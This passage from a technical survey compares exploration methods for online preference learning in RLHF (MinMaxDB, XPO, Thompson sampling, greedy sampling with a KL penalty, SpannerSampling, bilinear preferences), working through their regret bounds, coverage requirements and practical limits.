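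Li and colleagues distinguish training, where the aim is to get a good final model from few labels, from deployment, where users read the responses. A bound on the regret of both responses matters most in deployment. If prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the bound also gives a guarantee for a final model chosen at random from the policies used in past rounds, because its expected regret on a new prompt equals the run's expected average regret per round.

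### An illustrative loop

The following loop shows how MinMaxDB's rule could choose responses. It is an illustration, not a published method.

1. The language model draws $n$ responses to a prompt, here eight.
2. A preference model predicts the margin for each of the 28 pairs.
3. The learner solves MinMaxDB's program for these eight responses.
4. It draws two responses from the resulting distribution. If they are the same response, it skips the label.
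5. Otherwise an annotator picks the better one, and the preference model trains on the result.
6. From time to time, the designer trains the language model to produce responses that the preference model favours.

Suppose the preference model predicts that one of eight responses beats each of the others by a margin of 0.4 and that the other seven tie with one another. With $\gamma=100$, the exact solution gives the best response a probability of 0.67 and each of the others 0.047. The learner draws the same response twice for 47% of such prompts, so it needs labels for only about half of them. Solving the program takes very little time compared with generating eight responses.

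MinMaxDB's theorem covers steps 1 to 5 with $K=n$, if the context is the prompt and its eight candidates. Step 6 changes which candidates appear, but the online oracle's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, so the theorem still applies.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run such a loop with a language model. The experiments described earlier used other methods to choose pairs. ADPO took both responses from a fixed dataset, and SE-POPO is designed to compare the current model's response with one from a fixed sampler. Li and colleagues trained and deployed Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their own method. It estimates linear rewards by online mirror descent and uses separate criteria to choose queries in training and in deployment.

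### How many actions there are

The loop uses eight candidates because the full set of responses is far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the number of possible responses $K$ is $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$. MinMaxDB's regret bound would guarantee nothing until the number of rounds exceeded $K$.

With eight candidates and a class of a million functions, the bound is 0.19 per round after 30,000 rounds and 0.033 after a million. But it only compares the learner with the best of the eight. If the model gives a good response 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight is good is

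$$1-0.99^8\approx7.7\%.$$

For the other 92.3% of prompts, the learner could have zero regret and still give a bad response.

Drawing more candidates raises the chance of including a good one, but it takes 299 to raise that chance to 95%. The preference model would then have to predict 44,551 margins per prompt, and the regret bound after a million rounds would rise to 0.20 per round. A reward model would need only 299 predictions per prompt.

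A rule that selects from $n$ samples can output a given response with probability at most $n$ times its probability under the model, because the response must appear among the samples. So if the model gives good responses 1% of the time, no rule that picks from eight samples can give them more than 8% of the time. Exceeding this limit requires training the language model itself, as in step 6, and MinMaxDB's theorem doesn't show that this training will succeed.

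### What guarantee a fine-tuned network has

The loop also needs an online oracle, and there is no known useful regret bound for fine-tuning all of a large network's weights. The usual definition of oracle regret isn't useful for a network that can memorise its training data, because the network can fit every verdict exactly, including the noise, so the best function in hindsight has zero loss. If most duels are close, even an oracle that predicts the expected verdict perfectly has a loss of nearly 1 per round, so its regret grows linearly.

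MinMaxDB's proof needs less than this, because it only uses the oracle's excess loss over the true function $f^\star$. That excess can be small even if the class contains functions that memorise the data, but no general theorem bounds it for fine-tuned networks either.

One way to get a guarantee is to freeze all but the network's last layer. Li and colleagues build the features for their linear reward model this way. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also studies a class that includes such language models, and cites some evidence that fine-tuning a deep model behaves similarly.

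If margins are linear in the frozen features, online gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring the constant in that rate, MinMaxDB's regret bound with eight candidates is 0.48 per round after 30,000 rounds, so the strongest candidate could still win 74% of its duels against the learner. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.20 and the strongest candidate could win 60%. These guarantees are weak and require the frozen features to capture everything that affects the annotators' choices.

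Li and colleagues' own algorithm needs less time and storage than earlier methods for linear rewards, and the amount it needs per label doesn't grow as data accumulate. Its deployment regret is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ instead of $d\kappa\sqrt T$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. With 4,096 features, though, the bound is still uninformative. Even with $\kappa=5$, it comes to about 9 units of reward per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

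### Optimism through the training loss

Most RLHF theory changes the objective as well as the algorithm. It subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $y$ is the response, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best model under this objective, $\pi^\star_\beta$, reweights the reference model's responses:

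$$\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Rearranging this gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. A language model therefore implies a reward for each response, up to a constant per prompt, and DPO fits these implied rewards to comparisons.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add exploration to DPO with an algorithm called XPO. Each round has three steps:

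1. The current model and the reference model each produce one response to the prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better response.
3. The learner retrains the model on all the comparisons so far, minimising the DPO loss plus $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$, where the $\tilde y_i$ are the reference model's past responses.

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already gives. This is a form of optimism, as the formula for the implied reward shows. If the comparisons hold the reward of $\tilde y_i$ roughly fixed, lowering the probability of $\tilde y_i$ must raise $V(x_i)$, so the model explores as if better responses exist.

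Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final model falls short of the best by at most order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2T}{T}} .$$

Here $\Pi$ is the class of language models that the learner can represent, $R_{\max}$ is the reward range, and $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the implied rewards. The number $C$, called coverability, plays the role of $K$. It is small if some single distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any model in $\Pi$ gives it. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution, and it needn't be the reference model. (SE-POPO later removed the exponential dependence on the reward range, under different assumptions.)

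Without the extra term, learning can be extremely slow. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two responses in which online DPO, which draws both responses from the current model, stays at least 1/8 below the best objective value for

$$T\le\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with constant probability. For $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 comparisons. The reference model gives the better response so rarely that online DPO may never try it.

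MinMaxDB would avoid this problem if its list of actions included both responses, because its program gives every action a minimum probability. In the illustrative loop, the list contains only the model's own samples, so the better response would hardly ever be a candidate and the problem returns.

XPO's own difficulty is computational. The extra term makes the loss non-convex even for simple models, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks. In practice, the learner takes gradient steps with no guarantee of finding a good solution, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO while using significantly less preference data. In Chen and colleagues' later test, its advantage over iterative DPO was small.

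### Thompson sampling

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, explore by sampling at random instead of adding a bonus. Their algorithm keeps a posterior distribution over value functions, which predict the total reward still to come after each step. In each round, it draws one function from the posterior and acts greedily under it. The resulting response is compared with one from the previous round's policy. When the data leave a lot of uncertainty, the draws vary widely, so the learner tries many kinds of response.

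For responses of $H$ steps, regret is at most order $\kappa H\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors and a measure of the function class's size. Here $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, a version of the eluder dimension for problems with several steps. The theorem bounds regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior, which is weaker than a bound that holds for every problem.

The bound also has two drawbacks for language models. Feng and Fu give $\kappa=2$ for the BTL model, but the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so $\kappa$ is at least 4. Because the total reward in their setting can be as large as $H$, $\kappa$ grows like $e^H$. They also have to enlarge the function class to include every posterior average that can arise. Even if the original class is finite, the enlarged class can be so big that the bound becomes linear in $T$, as they acknowledge.

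Sampling from the exact posterior is impractical for a neural network. Feng and Fu note that approximate sampling can work similarly well but has no guarantee. The main text of their paper has no experiments.

### Why a KL penalty reduces the need to explore

XPO and Thompson sampling explore deliberately, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that this isn't always necessary. With a KL penalty, a learner that treats its current estimates as correct has regret of order $\log T$, both under the BTL model and under general preferences. Regret here is the shortfall in $J_\beta$, so this result is consistent with the earlier $\sqrt T$ lower bounds, which use a different benchmark.

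The penalty helps by making small errors much less harmful. Suppose response B is better than response A by 0.02, but the learner estimates that A is very slightly better. Without a penalty, the learner always chooses A and loses 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the best policy chooses B only 55% of the time. The learner chooses B about 50% of the time, so its shortfall in $J_\beta$ is only 0.0005.

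In general, a learner that uses an estimated reward $\hat r$ in place of $r$ produces a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(\hat r-r)}{2\beta}.$$

The approximation holds for small errors. If errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the squared errors shrink like $1/t$. Over a million rounds, $\sum1/t$ is about 14, while $\sum1/\sqrt t$ is about 2,000.

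The errors shrink only if the learner keeps collecting useful data, which the penalty also ensures. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the greedy policy gives each response at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model, so it can always sample any response that the reference model can.

With $R=1$, that factor is 0.37 for $\beta=1$ but only 0.000045 for $\beta=0.1$. The constants in the regret bounds can be correspondingly large. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 bound by Wu and colleagues for greedy sampling under general preferences, which is of order $e^{9/\beta}(\log T)^2$. The exponential factor is about 8,000 for $\beta=1$ and 66 million for $\beta=0.5$.

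A designer who cares about reward itself can't avoid this by ignoring the penalty. If the reference model puts total probability $q$ on the best responses, the benchmark $\pi^\star_\beta$ may fall short of the best reward by up to $\beta\ln(1/q)$. For $q=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.46, a large gap if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.046 requires $\beta=0.01$, where a factor like $e^{9/\beta}$ makes the regret bound useless. So greedy sampling has a strong guarantee when the designer wants to stay close to the reference model, but not when the aim is to find responses that the model rarely gives.

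#### Optimism and pessimism with a KL penalty

Turning the squared-error formula into a regret bound requires showing that the data are informative about the right responses. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and an offline analysis show this in opposite ways.

The proof in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reward estimates that err on the high side. The expected squared error of these estimates then increases as the policy moves from the one for the true rewards to the learner's policy, which is the one for the estimates. The error is therefore largest under the policy that an online learner uses to collect its data, which is convenient for learning.

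In the offline setting, the learner has to use data from the reference model. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use estimates that err on the low side, which makes the expected squared error largest under the best policy. The data therefore only have to cover the best policy's responses. With this coverage and a KL penalty, the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. They extend this result to duels under the BTL model. They also prove that, even with the penalty, the number of examples needed in the worst case has to grow in proportion to how poorly the reference model covers the best policy.

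### The base model's coverage

Coverage affects computation even when the learner can collect new data. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi measure it by

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. Roughly, it is the number of responses the learner has to draw from the base model before it sees a good one. If the base model gives good responses 1% of the time and the best policy almost always gives one, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 100 or more.

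In their framework, the learner can't search the space of responses directly. It can only draw samples from the base model or from models that it has trained. Foster and colleagues then prove that any algorithm that needs far fewer rewards than there are responses must, on some problem, draw at least order

$$\min\bigl\{C_{\text{cov}},\,e^{1/(2\beta)}\bigr\}$$

samples, when rewards have a range of 1 and the number of features is large enough.

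The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. The learner can draw from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Otherwise it has to guess model parameters that make that response likely, which takes a number of guesses exponential in the number of features. This limitation also applies to XPO, which can learn from few comparisons even when coverage is poor but may need an impractical amount of computation to find the right model to sample from.

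#### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and whose computation depends on coverage in the way the lower bound requires. It assumes that differences in reward are linear in $d$ features, and it works in two phases:

1. For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It requests feedback only if it finds a pair that differs in a direction its earlier data don't cover well.
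2. It then fits a linear reward and uses rejection sampling to produce better responses. It draws from the base model and accepts a response with a probability that increases with its estimated reward, but it disregards estimates in directions that the first phase left uncertain. It compares each accepted response with an ordinary one from the base model and refits the reward.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of reward queries is of order

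$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\,d^2}{\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

which doesn't depend on coverage. Drawing more samples in the first phase costs computation but no extra feedback. This is an important difference from the illustrative loop, whose regret bound grows with $\sqrt n$ as the number of candidates increases. SpannerSampling avoids that growth because a comparison between two responses also gives information about others with similar features. Foster and colleagues state the algorithm for numerical rewards but note that it extends readily to preferences.

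The extra computation continues after training, since the final policy also has to draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses from the base model for each one it gives. With a coefficient of 100, each answer takes about a hundred times as much computation. Using a model trained to give good responses directly would take less computation, but Foster and colleagues prove that algorithms that explore only with such models can't, in general, be efficient in both data and computation.

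For long responses, $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be very large even if the base model is nearly right at every step. If the best policy raises the probability of each of 100 tokens by a factor of 1.1, it raises the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 14,000. A multi-step version of the algorithm depends on the factor for a single token instead, but it requires the best policy to be a model that generates one token at a time.

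These results explain why a clever rule for choosing pairs can't compensate for a base model that almost never produces a good response. Because they are worst-case results for linear models, they don't determine how much coverage a particular task needs.

### Cyclic preferences and Nash-style training

When preferences are circular, there may be no best response to train towards. Nash-style training aims for a von Neumann winner, and best-response regret measures how far a policy is from one. Lee and colleagues use the *dual gap*. Without a penalty, this is the strongest opponent's chance of winning minus 1/2. If the learner draws both responses from the same policy, its best-response regret for the round is twice the dual gap.

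To learn circular preferences over many responses, they use a bilinear model. Each response has a vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and

$$\Pr(y\text{ beats }y'\mid x)=\mu\bigl(\phi(x,y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ is a link function such as the sigmoid. The unknown matrix $\Theta$ satisfies $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$, so swapping the responses flips the sign of the score.

Two features are enough for rock, paper, scissors. Place the three actions at equal distances around a circle and let

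$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score for two actions is then twice the sine of the angle between them, which is 1.73 for a 120-degree step in one direction and −1.73 in the other. With a sigmoid link, each action beats the next one 85% of the time.

#### Fast rates without KL

Lee and colleagues prove that logarithmic regret holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL penalty. A strongly convex penalty is one that curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic.

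The argument begins with a learner that plays the equilibrium for its estimate of $\Theta$. Let $X$ be its dual gap, $e$ the size of the error in the estimate, and $D$ the distance between the learner's policy and its strongest opponent. If a policy plays against itself, errors in the estimated preferences cancel, because overrating $y$ against $y'$ means underrating $y'$ against $y$. Errors therefore matter only to the extent that the opponent differs from the learner, so $X$ is at most of order $D\,e$, plus a term of order $e^2$. Strong convexity makes it costly for the opponent to move far from the learner, and this keeps $D$ at or below order $\sqrt{X/\beta}$. Combining the two gives

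$$X\lesssim e\sqrt{X/\beta}+e^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X\lesssim\frac{e^2}{\beta}+e^2 .$$

The regret is again proportional to the squared error. For greedy sampling, the resulting bound is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}},\;\frac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\},$$

leaving out the slope of the link function and some logarithms. It avoids the factor of $e^{9/\beta}$ and remains meaningful without a penalty.

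In exchange, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. $C_{\min}$ measures how much they vary and can't exceed $1/d$. The "greedy" learner uses this exploration policy for one of its two responses each round, and the regret counts only the other. That suits paid annotation, but a user who sees both responses would keep getting exploratory ones.

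The bound is also far too large for practical use. Ignoring constants, the smaller of the two expressions is about 1.8 million after a million rounds with 20 features, the best possible $C_{\min}$, and $\beta=1$. Lee and colleagues support the theory with preliminary numerical experiments.

MinMaxDB can use the same preference model on a short list of candidates without the exploration policy. If the link function is linear, the margin is a linear function of the 190 free entries of $\Theta$. With eight candidates and a million rounds, the regret bound is then about 0.26 per round, ignoring the constant in the oracle's regret. The computation is also easier, because MinMaxDB solves a convex program with eight unknowns, whereas Lee and colleagues assume an oracle that finds the equilibrium over all responses.

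### When a regression reduction makes sense

The table compares the main methods. Guarantees omit constants and most logarithmic factors, and their units differ.

| Method | Oracle | Complexity measure | Guarantee | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMaxDB on $n$ candidates | Online regression | $n$ and $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ | Regret $\sqrt{nT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$ | None |
| XPO | Minimiser of a non-convex loss | Coverability $C$ | Final shortfall $e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/T}$ | Matched DPO variants with less data |
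| Thompson sampling (Feng and Fu) | Posterior sampler and planner | Bellman eluder dimension $d$ | Regret $\kappa H\sqrt{dT}$ | None in the main text |
| Greedy sampling with KL | Fitted reward or preference model | $e^{9/\beta}$ in Wu and colleagues' bound | Regret $\log T$ | Comparable to more complex methods |
| SpannerSampling | Samples from the base model | $d$ for data, $C_{\text{cov}}$ for computation | $d^2/(\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ queries | None reported |
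| Greedy sampling, bilinear preferences | Likelihood fit and equilibrium solver | $d$ and $C_{\min}$ | Regret $d^4(\log T)^2/(\beta C_{\min})$ | Preliminary numerical tests |

A regression reduction is most attractive when the system already has a short list of candidates, such as a few samples from one model or answers from several models. The reduction doesn't assume hidden rewards or a particular kind of feature, and it works with prompts from any source. The code is also modular, and neither the preference model nor the sampling rule needs access to the language model's weights or probabilities. XPO, by contrast, changes the loss used to train the language model.

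For free-form text, the most serious problem is that the regret bound depends on $K$. Smooth regret partly addresses this. If the base measure is the base model and $h=1/C_{\text{cov}}$, the benchmark includes the best KL-regularised policy, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ replaces $K$ in the regret bound derived earlier for duels. But the learner would still have to solve the program over an enormous set of responses, and the bound would be useful only if the base model has good coverage.

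The lack of a KL term is easier to fix. Choosing among $n$ candidates from the reference model already limits the KL divergence from that model to $\ln n$, or 2.1 for eight candidates. To penalise divergence explicitly, the learner can add $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)$ to the margin of an opponent $q$ over the learner's distribution $p$, where $u$ is a reference distribution over the candidates and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The two terms cancel when the learner copies the opponent, so the argument that a solution exists and the step from prediction error to regret both still work. The penalised best-response regret is then at most $\sqrt{nT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}$. This extension is a short calculation, not a published theorem, and it doesn't achieve the logarithmic rate that makes KL penalties attractive in the theory.
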